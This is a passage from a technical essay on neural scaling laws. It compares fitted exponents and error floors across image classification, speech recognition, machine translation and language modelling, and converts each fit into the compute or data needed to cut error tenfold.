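With this much scatter, the result depends on which variable the fitted line predicts. Thompson and colleagues predicted error from computation. Predicting computation from error, with the same 51 models, would give a power of 3.9 instead of 9, because the two slopes always multiply to the share of variance explained (0.43/0.11 = 3.9). Cutting error tenfold would then take about 8,000 times more computation instead of a billion times more. For the 80 models in the revision, the two powers are closer, at 12.1 and 8.7. In a controlled experiment with little scatter, they would be almost equal.

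Thompson and colleagues argue that the pooled slope is still the better guide to the future, because controlled studies can mislead. Researchers often take a strong network and shrink it. If the smaller versions are unusually bad, the curve looks steep even though the large version is no better than its rivals. Their example is NASNet, a family of image networks designed by computer search. Its error implies a power of 5.3 in operations per pass, compared with about 12 for the field. If that trend continued, a NASNet as large as one of the biggest vision models would have an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the best real result, but no such NASNet has appeared.

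The example is a good reason not to extrapolate a steep curve very far, but it is weaker support for the pooled line. A floor on error would also make a family of networks improve quickly while its error is high and slowly afterwards, and the pooled regression doesn't include a floor either. EfficientNet, which was near the best at most sizes, has a power of 12.3. This agrees with the result for the field, but it comes from only one family.

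### Vision transformers and a visible floor

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports a controlled experiment at Google that was large enough to show the error curve bending. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. The team trained versions with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, most of them from a private collection with noisy, semi-automatic labels. They removed near-duplicates of the test pictures from that collection. They then tested each network on ImageNet, either after training the whole network further on that dataset or after fitting a simple classifier on top of the frozen network with ten labelled photographs per category.

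For a little over two powers of ten in compute, the best results followed a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line bent at both ends. Tiny models did better than a power law predicts, because even a trivial guess is sometimes right, and the largest models levelled off above zero error. Zhai and colleagues therefore fitted

E = a·(C + d)^(−b) + c,

where C is compute, b the exponent and c the floor, while d accounts for the bend at the small end.

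Their published results can be used to trace the bend. The table lists five networks on or near the best curve, all trained on the 3-billion-image collection. Training compute is the number of images processed times the operations per image, multiplied by three to include the backward pass.

| Network | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Error with ten examples per category | Local slope from the row above |
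|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 87 million | 6 × 10^18 | 49.9% | |
| B/16 | 86 million | 5 × 10^19 | 34.0% | 0.18 |
| L/16 | 303 million | 6 × 10^20 | 23.2% | 0.16 |
| g/14 | 1.0 billion | 8 × 10^21 | 16.7% | 0.13 |
| G/14 | 1.8 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 15.1% | 0.05 |

A single curve with an exponent of 0.28 and a floor of 12% reproduces all five errors to within a percentage point. On that curve, cutting the error above the floor tenfold takes about 3,700 times more compute, and no amount of compute brings the total error below 12%. Five points can't determine the floor exactly. An exponent of 0.23 with a floor of 10% fits almost as well and raises the multiple to about 20,000. If we assume no floor, the first two rows alone imply that cutting the total error tenfold takes about 300,000 times more compute, while the last two imply a multiple of 10^20.

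Part of this floor comes from the test, which allows only ten labelled examples per category. When Zhai and colleagues trained the largest network further on all of ImageNet, its error fell to 9.55%, the best result at the time.

More compute also reduced error only when the data and the network grew with it. With 30 million images, the L/16 network reached an error of 27.8% after 400,000 training steps. Training for ten times as many steps on the same images raised the error to 32.8%. With 3 billion images, the error after the longer run was 18.5%.

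### The same networks on different data

CLIP, a method that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions instead of category labels. It trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption get similar numerical representations. To classify a photograph, the system compares it with a short description of each category and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the test.

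OpenAI kept its training data private. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained the same kinds of networks on LAION, a public collection of up to 2 billion captioned pictures. They fitted power laws without a floor to the best models at each level of total training compute, then did the same for OpenAI's models.

| Test | Exponent, LAION data | Multiple for one nine | Exponent, OpenAI data | Multiple for one nine |
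|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 0.11 | 10^9 | 0.16 | 2 × 10^6 |
| Harder variants of ImageNet | 0.13 | 5 × 10^7 | 0.24 | 15,000 |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | 0.08 | 3 × 10^12 | 0.05 | 10^20 |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | 0.19 | 2 × 10^5 | 0.10 | 10^10 |

In the retrieval tests, the system must find the picture that matches a caption, and it fails if that picture isn't among its first five choices. The curve was steeper with OpenAI's data for classification and with LAION for retrieval. Cherti and colleagues suspect that the data caused the difference, since the network designs were identical and the training methods nearly so. Varying the number of pictures per training step, the main difference in method, changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5%. OpenAI may have collected pictures that resemble ImageNet's categories, while LAION's creators kept pictures that an existing CLIP model scored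 as a good match for their captions.

That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for the size of the difference. Each of OpenAI's exponents comes from three models, and nobody outside the company could train more on the same data. The LAION exponent of 0.11 equals the slope that Thompson and colleagues found in 2020, but the match doesn't confirm either figure, because the LAION exponent describes total training compute for a single method and the 2020 slope describes operations per pass across many methods.

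### Denser measurements in 2025

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with many more runs in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*. They combined 15 network configurations with 11 training lengths and tuned the settings for each run. Their networks trained on each picture fewer than three times, while those in the longest runs by Cherti and colleagues trained on each picture about 17 times, even with the full 2 billion pictures. They compared CLIP with MaMMUT, a method that also trains the system to write captions.

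This time the fits included an error floor. On DataComp, a public collection of 1.4 billion captioned pictures, CLIP's zero-shot ImageNet error had an exponent of 0.227 and a floor of 11.1%, while MaMMUT's had an exponent of 0.233 and a floor of 7.6%. Cutting the error above the floor tenfold therefore takes about 25,000 times more compute with CLIP and 20,000 times more with MaMMUT.

The compute multiples for total error are much larger. At 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, the fits predict an error of 20.4% for CLIP and 18.4% for MaMMUT. Halving MaMMUT's error would take about 3,600 times more compute, while CLIP's can't be halved because half of 20.4% is below its floor. Under these fits, neither model's total error can fall tenfold, because that would also put it below the floor.

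These fits also help explain the exponent of 0.11 from 2022. At 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, the local slope of CLIP's total error is 0.227 × (20.4 − 11.1)/20.4, or about 0.10. The two studies used different data, so the comparison is loose, but an exponent of 0.11 without a floor and one of 0.227 with a floor can describe nearly the same measurements. The fit without a floor implies that cutting total error tenfold takes a billion times more compute, while the fit with a floor implies that cutting reducible error tenfold takes 25,000 times more and that total error can't be cut tenfold.

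*Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) argues that researchers should judge such formulas by how well they predict the results of larger models, rather than by how closely they fit the models already measured, and applies this test to image classification among other fields. Nezhurina and colleagues similarly fitted their curves to the runs that used less compute and compared the predictions with the runs that used more. The formula with a floor predicted better than the one without, which is better evidence for a floor than a close fit alone.

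The exponents are less certain than the predictions. When the team kept the learning rate constant during training instead of gradually lowering it, CLIP's exponent fell to 0.168, with a floor of 12.1%, and MaMMUT's rose to 0.379, with a floor of 19.8%. Cutting reducible error tenfold would then take about 900,000 times the compute for CLIP and 430 times for MaMMUT. Yet a large MaMMUT model trained in the usual way reached an error of 19.7%, just below the estimated floor. Nezhurina and colleagues warn against ranking methods by their exponents alone, since a method with a steep exponent can also have a high floor. They compare the whole curves instead and find that MaMMUT does better than CLIP only above roughly 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP.

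The large MaMMUT model also missed its forecast of 18%. The team blames repetition, since the model was trained on each picture about nine times. On the fitted curve, the shortfall is equivalent to wasting nearly half of the training compute.

### Wrong labels in the test

Some ImageNet test images are labeled wrongly, and others show several objects but carry only one label. These faults keep measured error above zero, however good the network.

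ReaL is a second set of labels for the same test pictures that accepts several answers where several are correct, and results on it give an idea of the size of the problem. Zhai and colleagues list BiT-L, an earlier Google network, with an error of 12.46% on the original labels and 9.46% on ReaL. The three-point difference comes from the labels, since the network is the same. If three points were the floor, the 9.55% error of the largest vision transformer could fall only about threefold, or half of a nine. Progress would slow well before that. With an exponent of 0.227, halving the 9.55% would take about 300 times more compute, compared with 21 times if the labels were perfect.

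Three points is only a rough guide, because a network that trains on ImageNet can learn the annotators' habits, such as which of two objects they tend to name, and so match labels that a careful person would dispute. Between BiT-L and the largest vision transformer, error fell by 23% on the original labels but by only 3% on ReaL, from 9.46% to 9.19%. Zhai and colleagues took this as a sign that ImageNet was close to saturation. Their network also had higher accuracy than Meta Pseudo Labels on the original labels, 90.45% to 90.2%, but lower accuracy on ReaL, 90.81% to 91.02%.

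## Speech recognition and machine translation since 2017

Baidu's 2017 exponents imply that cutting speech recognition errors tenfold takes about 10^5 times as much compute, and cutting translation errors tenfold takes about 10^13 times as much. Researchers have since repeated these measurements with transformers and far more data, up to 360,000 hours of speech and 2.2 billion sentence pairs. For speech, the new estimates are also near 10^5 for models under a billion parameters, but in most languages error falls much more slowly above that size. For translation, the later data exponents are two to three times as large as Baidu's main one, but they describe cross-entropy loss, whereas Baidu counted wrong word pieces.

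### Counting errors in a transcript

The word error rate of a speech recogniser, as Thompson and colleagues define it, is the smallest number of changes that would turn its transcript into a correct one, called the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference. Each change replaces, removes or adds one word. If a recogniser gets one word of a ten-word sentence wrong, leaves out another and adds a word that nobody said, its word error rate is 30%. For languages such as Chinese and Japanese, researchers use the character error rate, which counts characters instead of words.

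Word error rate counts inserted words as errors, so it can exceed 100%. When the rate is low, it is roughly the share of words that are wrong, and a tenfold cut adds a nine to accuracy, for example from 90% to 99%. Above about 50%, this interpretation no longer holds.

### Amazon's acoustic models

Droppo and Elibol's *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) measured how well networks predict sound rather than how well they transcribe it. Working at Amazon Alexa, they used 23,000 hours of voice commands without transcripts. Each network received speech as 100 snapshots per second of the sound's frequencies and predicted ten consecutive snapshots. The loss was the absolute difference between the predicted and actual values. Developers can use networks trained this way as the first stage of a speech recogniser.

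The pair compared LSTMs with transformers and plotted loss against training compute. For each design, they drew a curve marking the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each level of compute. Both curves had a floor of 0.306. The loss above this floor fell with a compute exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so cutting it tenfold takes about 970,000 times as much compute with LSTMs and 120,000 times as much with transformers. Small LSTMs did better than small transformers, but transformers eventually pull ahead because their loss falls faster. The choice of architecture thus changed the compute multiple by a factor of eight, whereas Baidu had found that it barely changed the data exponent.

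Droppo and Elibol also fitted the loss against hours of training speech, and found an exponent of only 0.019. This exponent describes total loss, nearly all of which was floor, and implies that a tenfold cut requires 10^51 times more data. On their fitted curve, going from 180 to 1,000 hours of speech lowers the loss from 0.335 to 0.324, while the floor in that experiment was 0.316. Subtracting the floor from both losses gives an exponent of about 0.5 and a data multiple of roughly 100. With the floor of 0.306 from the compute experiment, the exponent is 0.27 and the multiple roughly 4,000. The data multiple therefore changes fortyfold with a difference of 0.01 in the floor, and by nearly fifty powers of ten if the floor is left out.

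None of these figures measures how many words a recogniser would get wrong. Droppo and Elibol assumed that a lower prediction loss is useful and left its relation to speech recognition for later work.

### Speech models with up to 18 billion parameters

In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured transcription errors directly. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and the chip company NVIDIA, trained 13 transformers to transcribe and translate speech in 150 languages. Seven of them, with 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, learned from the same 180,000 hours of recordings. These seven also had identical training settings, including the number of training steps, so compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The multiples below therefore apply to both compute and parameters, as long as the data stays the same.

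For each language, the team fitted a power law without a floor to the error rate. Earlier researchers had done the same for systems in which a language model re-ranks a recogniser's candidate transcripts, and *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) also cites that work. Model size explained about 95% of the variation in error within a language. The exponents in the table come from straight-line fits to the logarithms of the error rates the team published for 102 languages. The last two columns use only the results at 1 billion and 18 billion parameters.

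| Language (hours of training speech) | Error at 0.25 billion parameters | At 1 billion | At 18 billion | Exponent, all seven sizes | Multiple for one nine | Exponent, 1 to 18 billion | Multiple for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (73,000) | 16.8% | 9.7% | 7.7% | 0.16 | 3 × 10^6 | 0.08 | 3 × 10^12 |
| German (3,700) | 27.0% | 12.7% | 9.5% | 0.22 | 41,000 | 0.10 | 9 × 10^9 |
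| Italian (700) | 37.9% | 13.9% | 9.8% | 0.28 | 3,300 | 0.12 | 2 × 10^8 |
| Georgian (90) | 130.9% | 106.3% | 45.1% | 0.26 | 8,000 | 0.30 | 2,400 |
| Somali (12) | 96.3% | 79.8% | 70.9% | 0.07 | 3 × 10^14 | 0.04 | 3 × 10^24 |

The exponents differ fourfold between languages, and the multiples differ by eleven powers of ten. The amount of training speech explains only part of this, accounting for about half of the variation in error rates across all the languages. Chen and colleagues concluded that no single data law would fit every language. They point to spelling as one other cause, since Italian and Spanish are written much as they sound, while English and French are not. Georgian is the only one of these five languages whose curve gets steeper. Small models failed at it completely, making more errors than there were words, so its exponent mostly describes how a model starts to work at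 all.

For English, German and Italian, most of the improvement came below 1 billion parameters. A power law without an error floor misses the smallest English model's result by three percentage points, while a curve with a floor of 7.5% and an exponent of 0.85 comes within 0.6 points of all seven English results. On that curve, cutting the error above the floor tenfold takes 15 times as many parameters, and no number of parameters brings the total error below 7.5%. Seven results are too few to determine the floor and exponent exactly. All seven models also had the same data and number of training steps, either of which could have held the larger ones back, so the floor is not necessarily a limit of English speech recognition.

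In the team's results on six other English test sets, the average word error rate fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. Error fell by a factor of 1.92 as parameters grew 36-fold, so the exponent is log 1.92 / log 36, or 0.18. At that rate, a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/0.18), or about 300,000, times as many parameters, and reaching 0.63% would require a model with nearly 3 × 10^15. Between 2 and 9 billion parameters, however, the error fell by only 11.3%. That gives an exponent of 0.08, at which a tenfold cut would take about 3 × 10^12 times as many parameters. The English row of the table, which is based on different recordings, has the same exponent.

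Chen and colleagues trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 11,000 to 180,000 hours of speech, and for many languages the error soon stopped falling as they added more data of the same kind. For some it rose, probably because similar languages, such as Chinese and Cantonese, interfered with each other. When they added another 180,000 hours from YouTube, the error fell a great deal for several languages that had levelled off, including Korean, Polish and Dutch. They attribute the gain to the variety of the new recordings.

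Part of the remaining error comes from choosing the wrong written form rather than misrecognizing sounds. The Japanese sound sequence "hashi" can be written in three scripts, and a transcript in the wrong one counts as an error. When the team converted everything to a single script before scoring Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin, small models did nearly as well as large ones, so larger models had mostly improved at choosing the written form. A single error rate can therefore combine one component that has almost stopped falling with another that is still falling steadily.

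### Speech exponents compared with 2017

Baidu's speech result converts to a compute exponent of about 0.19. Droppo and Elibol measured 0.197 for transformers, and the OWLS models had exponents of 0.16 to 0.18 for English across their full range. These values are similar but not directly comparable, because the methods differed. Baidu counted wrong characters, assumed no error floor, and increased data and model size together. Droppo and Elibol measured a different loss above a floor, and Chen and colleagues, who trained the OWLS models, increased only model size.

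The largest OWLS model allows a closer comparison because the team trained it a second time, on 360,000 hours. English data about doubled, and on Baidu's data exponent of 0.299 the error should have fallen by 19%. On LibriSpeech, a test made from audiobooks, the error stayed at 2.0%. Korean data grew almost twelvefold, which should have halved the error, but on a test of Korean conversation it fell only from 15.2% to 15.0%. Both training runs had the same number of steps, so the second model made fewer passes over its data, and YouTube recordings may not help much with audiobooks. Even so, Baidu's exponent would have been a poor forecast of the gain from simply adding recordings. Lower error is possible on LibriSpeech, since Canary, a model trained on only four European languages, scores 1.5%.

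### Cross-entropy and BLEU

Translation has no simple error rate, because a sentence usually has many correct translations. Researchers use two substitutes, both of which compare the system's output with one human translation, again called the reference.

One measure of translation error is cross-entropy loss on the tokens of the reference translation. Google's translation models of around 300 million parameters level off at a loss of about 0.87, so they typically give the right token a probability of 42%. Cutting that loss tenfold would raise the typical probability to 92%. No system could reach this on ordinary text, because the human translator could often have chosen a different word, and a system can't tell from the source sentence which one they chose.

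BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) measures how much a system's output overlaps with a reference translation. The score is the geometric mean of the shares of single words and two-, three- and four-word runs in the output that also appear in the reference. Output shorter than the reference loses points. A perfect score is 1, usually written as 100, and requires a word-for-word copy of the reference. Thompson and colleagues note that even a human translator may not achieve it.

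A gain in BLEU therefore can't be converted into nines. The gap between a score and 100 includes correct translations that differ from the reference, and nobody knows how large that part is. The score also isn't proportional to the number of correct words. Suppose each word matches the reference independently with probability q. The four shares are then q, q², q³ and q⁴, and their geometric mean is q^2.5. If BLEU doubles from 20 to 40, q rises from 53% to 69%, so the share of unmatched words falls from 47% to 31%, which is less than a fifth of a nine on a logarithmic scale.

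Three studies of translation each fitted a different formula to the relation between BLEU and loss: a power law, an exponential and a nearly straight line. The three formulas give similar values over a narrow range but diverge when extrapolated. Extrapolation can also give impossible scores. In speech translation from English to German, the OWLS models' BLEU rose from 16.6 to 28.9 as model size grew from 1 to 9 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues fit BLEU with a power law in model size, and a power law through these two results reaches the maximum score of 100 at 1.2 trillion parameters and exceeds it for larger models.

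Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, add that BLEU has become less sensitive to human preferences as systems have improved. Researchers have begun to replace it with scores from trained models, such as COMET and BLEURT.

### Making the translation model larger

Most dedicated translation systems have an encoder, which processes the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues trained 95 transformers at Google on 2.2 billion English-German sentence pairs, and varied the depth of the encoder and decoder separately. The version published in 2022 covers 200 models with up to 4 billion parameters and adds translation between English and Chinese.

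A power law in the total number of parameters fitted poorly, because a parameter added to the decoder lowered the loss more than one added to the encoder. They fitted this formula instead:

L = A·N_e^(−p_e)·N_d^(−p_d) + F,

where N_e and N_d are the numbers of parameters in the encoder and decoder, p_e and p_d are their exponents, and F is the floor. On one test set, the share of variance explained rose from 79% to 99%. The formula also predicted the loss of models that the team had not used in the fit.

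If the encoder and decoder grow by the same factor, their exponents (p_e and p_d) add up, and cutting the reducible loss tenfold takes 10^(1/(p_e + p_d)) times as many parameters. Growing only one of them is much less efficient. With made-up exponents of 0.2 for the encoder and 0.3 for the decoder, the multiple is 100 if both grow, about 2,150 if only the decoder grows, and 100,000 if only the encoder does. The decoder's exponent was larger on every test set. The best split gives each part parameters in proportion to its exponent, but adding layers equally to both did almost as well.

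The exponents depended strongly on whether the source or the reference was the original text. Some tests paired original English sentences with German references written by professional translators, while others paired original German references with English translations. Translated text tends to be plainer and more predictable. To bring the reducible loss below 0.05 on all the tests with translated references, the team needed a model 2.5 times larger than their baseline. They estimated that the tests with original German references would require one 11 times larger. Because all the models trained for the same number of steps, the compute multiples are about the same.

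Lower loss didn't always bring better translations. On tests with original references, BLEU rose as loss fell. On tests with translated references, loss kept falling as the models grew, but BLEU got worse beyond a certain size. BLEURT showed the same pattern, so a quirk of BLEU probably doesn't explain it. For the latter tests, an exponent for loss doesn't reliably predict whether quality will improve or decline.

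### Adding sentence pairs

Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained much smaller transformers, with 0.4 to 56 million parameters, on public datasets of up to 51 million sentence pairs. They fitted loss against data and model size together, without a term for a minimum loss. The data exponent applies when the model is large enough not to limit the result, and the parameter exponent applies when there is enough data.

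| Translation into English from | Data exponent | Data multiple for one nine | Parameter exponent | Parameter multiple for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.35 | 720 | 0.13 | 5 × 10^7 |
| Russian | 0.38 | 430 | 0.11 | 1.2 × 10^9 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 210 | 0.12 | 2 × 10^8 |

A tenfold cut in total loss requires both increases in the German row at once. With the same number of passes over the data, compute grows by a factor of 720 × (5 × 10^7), or about 3.5 × 10^10, which corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.095. The same calculation gives factors of 5 × 10^11 for Russian and 5 × 10^10 for Chinese.

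These compute figures are probably too high. The two German exponents imply that the best model size grows as the 2.7th power of the amount of data, well above the upper limit of 1 that Hestness and colleagues argued for in 2019. A likely explanation is that the fit had no floor, which would make the parameter exponent too small. The exponents also changed slightly when Gordon and colleagues refitted them to a small part of the data. The Russian parameter exponent of 0.11 shifted by up to 0.024, enough to change the parameter multiple by a factor of roughly 100.

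They used their curves to project that, for Tagalog and Swahili, spending about $60,000 on human translations would roughly double the available data and raise BLEU by 10 to 15 points. A large gain in BLEU can correspond to a small reduction in loss. With a data exponent like German's, doubling the data lowers the loss by 22%, which is about a tenth of a tenfold reduction on a log scale.

Bansal and colleagues measured data exponents at a larger scale, with 0.5 to 512 million sentence pairs. They kept each network's size fixed and fitted

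L = A·(1/D + K)^p,

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, p is the data exponent and K depends on the network's capacity. While data is scarce, 1/D is much larger than K, and loss falls as D^(−p). Once data is plentiful, the loss levels off at A·K^p, and only a larger network can lower it.

For an English-to-German transformer of about 300 million parameters, the data exponent p was 0.285, so a tenfold cut in loss would take about 3,200 times more data if the network never ran out of capacity. It runs out at around 18 million sentence pairs. On the fitted curve, loss is 2.4 with half a million pairs and 0.88 with 512 million, and unlimited data would lower it only to 0.87, a total fall of less than threefold. Near this plateau, the same formula gives an exponent of 1 for the loss above the plateau, and separate fits to the largest data sets came close to that for the smaller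 networks. A researcher could therefore use the same training runs to report that a tenfold cut takes 3,200 times more data or 10 times more, depending on which part of the curve they fit and whether they subtract the plateau.

Changing the architecture barely changed p. A single exponent of 0.285 fitted the standard transformer, a hybrid with an LSTM decoder, and a decoder-only transformer, the design used in large language models such as GPT. When data was scarce, the hybrid needed only about 8% more sentence pairs to match the standard transformer. This extends Baidu's finding about architectures to translation, for which Baidu had tested only one design.

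The exponent p is uncertain. Random differences between training runs changed the loss by up to 2%, which gives p a standard deviation of 0.02. When the team tuned dropout for each amount of data instead of using one setting throughout, p fell from 0.27 to 0.23, and the multiple of data needed to cut error tenfold rose from about 5,000 to 22,000.

### Noisy and machine-made training data

Most translation data comes from web pages, and many of the sentence pairs are mismatched or badly translated. Bansal and colleagues trained on such a collection before and after filtering out the worst pairs. Loss fell with the number of pairs with an exponent of 0.278 in both cases. Filtering lowered the constant, so when data was scarce, it took about 1.8 times as many unfiltered pairs to reach the same loss. With plentiful data, the loss levelled off at the same value either way.

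The team then damaged clean data by changing characters, deleting words and shuffling some of the pairs. A common exponent of 0.296 fitted the clean and the damaged data, but the fitted curves level off at a loss of 0.87 with clean data, 1.0 with noise in the source sentences, and nearly 2.0 with noise in the translations. For a network of that size, no amount of extra data makes up for noise in the translations, and this limit does not show up in the exponent.

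Back-translation did lower the exponent, from 0.27 for human translations to about 0.2. Developers using this method machine-translate genuine German text into English, then train an English-to-German system on the result. The lower exponent raises the data multiple needed to cut error tenfold from 5,000 to about 100,000. A better back-translation system lowered the whole error curve without making it steeper. The exponents may differ because a machine translator repeats the same mistakes, whereas random noise averages out over many examples.

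Ghorbani and colleagues found a related limit when they varied model size. With back-translated training data, test loss stopped improving at about 400 million parameters and then got worse. The system that produced the data had 380 million parameters, and they suspect that a model gains little from data made by a smaller one. When they instead trained on German text machine-translated from English, even their smallest models reached a loss of about 0.16 on that kind of text. The loss is this low because machine translations are predictable, so it doesn't measure their quality.

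The origin of the test text affected the data exponent less than the model-size exponent. Bansal and colleagues found similar data exponents whether the source or the reference was the original. Adding only data would produce nearly parallel curves for the two kinds of test, while enlarging only the model would produce very different ones.

### The fiftieth power

Thompson and colleagues also analyzed published results for English-to-French translation. They fitted 13 systems and found that error falls as the 0.02 power of hardware burden, so computation grows as roughly the 50th power of performance. Cutting error tenfold would take about 10^50 times as much computation. This estimate has the same rounding problem as the one for object detection, which had the same slope.

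The error in this fit appears to be 100 minus the BLEU score, since the best system's "error rate" of 54.4% matches a BLEU score of 45.6. Cutting that error tenfold would require a BLEU score of about 95, and a professional translator would have no reason to match a reference translation that closely. On the fitted line, even reducing the error to 30% would cost 10^15 dollars.

A floor could largely explain why the multiple is as large as 10 to the 50th power. If 50 of the 54.4 points were differences between equally good translations, the local slope of 0.02 would correspond to an exponent of about 0.25 above the floor, and cutting the error above the floor tenfold would take about 10,000 times the compute. The 50 points are only an assumption, but the example shows that a slope of 0.02 may reveal little about how quickly real mistakes decline. For English to German, Thompson and colleagues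 found no significant slope, which they attributed to the systems differing very little in computing power. No second language pair therefore supports the French result.

### Translation exponents compared with 2017

The table puts the data exponents side by side.

| Study and data | What the exponent describes | Data exponent | Data multiple for one nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, best model for each amount of data | wrong word pieces, no floor | 0.128 | 6 × 10^7 |
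| Baidu, networks of fixed size | wrong word pieces above the plateau | 0.30 to 0.36 | 600 to 2,150 |
| Gordon and colleagues | loss, with a large enough model | 0.35 to 0.43 | 210 to 720 |
| Bansal and colleagues, human translations | loss, while data is scarce | 0.27 to 0.30 | 2,400 to 4,900 |
| Bansal and colleagues, back-translations | loss, while data is scarce | 0.20 | 100,000 |

Bansal and colleagues write that Baidu's and Gordon's exponents fall in the same range as their own, 0.25 to 0.3. That is roughly true of Baidu's fixed-size networks, but Gordon's exponents are all higher, and Baidu's main exponent is less than half as large. The main exponent is the most comparable to the later ones, because it describes total error when the model is large enough for its data, and they describe total loss. By that comparison, the 2017 and later results disagree.

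The switch from LSTMs to transformers doesn't easily explain the gap, because the hybrid with an LSTM decoder had the same exponent as the transformer. The measure of error may matter more, since Baidu counted wrong word pieces and the later studies measured loss. On ImageNet, though, Baidu's exponents for loss and top-1 error differed only slightly. Fitting both measures to the same translation runs would settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

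The exponents imply very different amounts of compute. With an exponent of 0.285, cutting total loss tenfold takes between 2 × 10^5 and 10^7 times more compute, depending on whether model size grows with the square root of the data or in proportion to it. Gordon's German exponents give 3.5 × 10^10, and Baidu's main exponent gives 10^13. All three calculations leave out the loss floor, and when the reference is original human text, none of these amounts of compute would cut total loss tenfold.

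## OpenAI's 2020 language-model study and its successors

Language modelling had the shallowest curves of the four fields Baidu studied. OpenAI measured them again three years later, this time with transformers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that total cross-entropy loss falls with a compute exponent of 0.050, within the range of 0.039 to 0.053 implied by Baidu's results. At 0.050, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, and cutting it tenfold takes 10^20 times as much. Later teams used different text and optimizers, and often far more compute, but nearly all their fits without a loss floor also gave exponents near 0.05.

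### Three exponents from one family of models

The OpenAI team trained transformers to predict the next token in WebText2, a collection of 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. When embeddings were left out, models of different depths fell on the same curve of loss against parameter count. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

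To isolate the effect of model size, the team trained each model on the full data set until it had almost stopped improving. To measure the effect of data, they trained one large network on subsets of the text and ended each run when its loss on test text stopped falling. To measure the effect of compute, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss at each level of training compute.

| Resource | Exponent | Multiple to halve the loss | Multiple to cut it tenfold |
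|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.095 | 1,500 | 3 × 10^10 |
| Parameters | 0.076 | 9,000 | 10^13 |
| Compute | 0.050 | 1 million | 10^20 |

Kaplan and colleagues fitted all three curves without a floor on the loss. They saw no sign of the loss levelling off, though they noted that it eventually must. The compute curve covers eight powers of ten. At an exponent of 0.050, loss falls by a factor of 2.5 over that range, which is 40% of a tenfold cut on a logarithmic scale.

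### Why only the compute exponent prices a training run

The parameter and data exponents each give the price of one resource and assume that the developer already has enough of the others. A training run has to pay for everything at once. In the rule C ≈ 6·N·D, the number of tokens D is the batch size B (the number of tokens the model processes before each update to its parameters) times the number of updates S, so

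C ≈ 6·N·B·S.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out how these three factors grow when a developer lowers the loss using as little compute as possible. With the exponent of 0.076, a tenfold cut requires a model 10^13.2 times larger. Larger batches give a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, but beyond a critical size the extra tokens are mostly wasted. This critical size grows as the loss falls, by a factor of 10^4.8 for a tenfold cut. The number of updates grows by only 10^1.3. Multiplying the three factors gives 10^19.2, and model size accounts for more than two-thirds of those powers of ten. The total corresponds to a compute exponent of 0.052, close to the 0.050 the team measured directly.

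The measured exponent also depends on a correction for batch size. Most runs used the same batch size, which was inefficient for some of them. The uncorrected curve has an exponent of 0.057. The team estimated how much compute each run would have needed with a small batch, and recommended using the resulting exponent, 0.050, for forecasts. Using 0.057 instead would lower the multiple for a tenfold cut to 3 × 10^17.

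The team also found that its curves contradict each other when extended far enough. On the most compute-efficient path, a tenfold cut in loss comes with about a million times as many training tokens (10^4.8 × 10^1.3), but the data curve requires 3 × 10^10 times as many. The compute curve must therefore fail, and the team estimated that this would happen at or before about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. That is a few hundred times the compute of its largest runs. Training Qwen3-8B took about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the central estimate.

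The predicted loss at the crossing point is 1.7, which Kaplan and colleagues conjectured might be roughly the lowest loss possible for natural language. Their largest model had a loss of about 2.3 on the fitted curve, so a tenfold cut would bring it to 0.23, far below that estimate. The multiple of 10^20 follows correctly from extending the straight line, but the team did not expect the line to continue.

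### The exponent in later studies

An appendix to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, published in February 2026, surveys the compute exponents that researchers have measured since. The table lists those fitted to total loss without a floor.

| Model or method | Training text | Largest compute (FLOP) | Compute exponent | Multiple to cut loss tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
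| Kaplan and colleagues | WebText2 | 2 × 10^21 | 0.050 | 10^20 |
| GPT-3 | Common Crawl | 3 × 10^23 | 0.048 | 7 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla | MassiveText | 3 × 10^21 | 0.05 | 10^20 |
| GPT-4 | private | over 3 × 10^24 | 0.067 | 8 × 10^14 |
| DeepSeek | private | 5 × 10^23 | 0.048 | 7 × 10^20 |
| Porian and colleagues | OpenWebText2 | 10^20 | 0.050 | 10^20 |
| DiLoCo | C4 and Dolma | 10^23 | 0.048 | 7 × 10^20 |
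| CompleteP | SlimPajama | 10^21 | 0.051 to 0.056 | 7 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^19 |
| Muon | FineWeb | 2 × 10^20 | 0.049 to 0.051 | 4 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^20 |
| The survey's own models | FineWeb | 10^21 | 0.043 to 0.048 | 7 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^23 |

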